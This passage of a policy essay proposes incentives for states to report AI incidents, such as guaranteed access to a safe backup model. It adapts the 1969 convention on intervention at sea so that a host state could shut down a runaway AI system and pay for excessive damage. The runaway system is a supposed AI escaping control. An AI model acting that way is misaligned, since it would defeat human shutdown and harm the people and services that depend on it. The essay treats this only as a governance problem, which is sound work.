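Some countries would value access to AI models more than money. A state that reported an incident could receive guaranteed access to a safe backup model and help from the developer's engineers. The "trusted partners" scheme that allies discussed at Evian would have given access to selected friendly countries. A guarantee tied to reporting would also have to include countries that Washington does not favor, because a runaway system could appear there too. The guarantee would have to exclude the dangerous model, since continued access to it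 would defeat the shutdown.

The *Torrey Canyon* led to a treaty that could serve as a starting point. Under the 1969 convention on intervention at sea, a coastal state may act against a foreign ship that threatens it with serious oil pollution. The state must consult the ship's home state first, unless the emergency is too urgent to wait. It must pay for any damage it does beyond what was reasonably necessary.

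An AI version of that rule would let a host state stop a runaway system immediately, but would require the state to pay if it carelessly went too far, such as by closing ten data centres when the evidence pointed to only one. A hospital that relied on the data centre officials were right to close would still get nothing under this rule, so its patients would need the fund.
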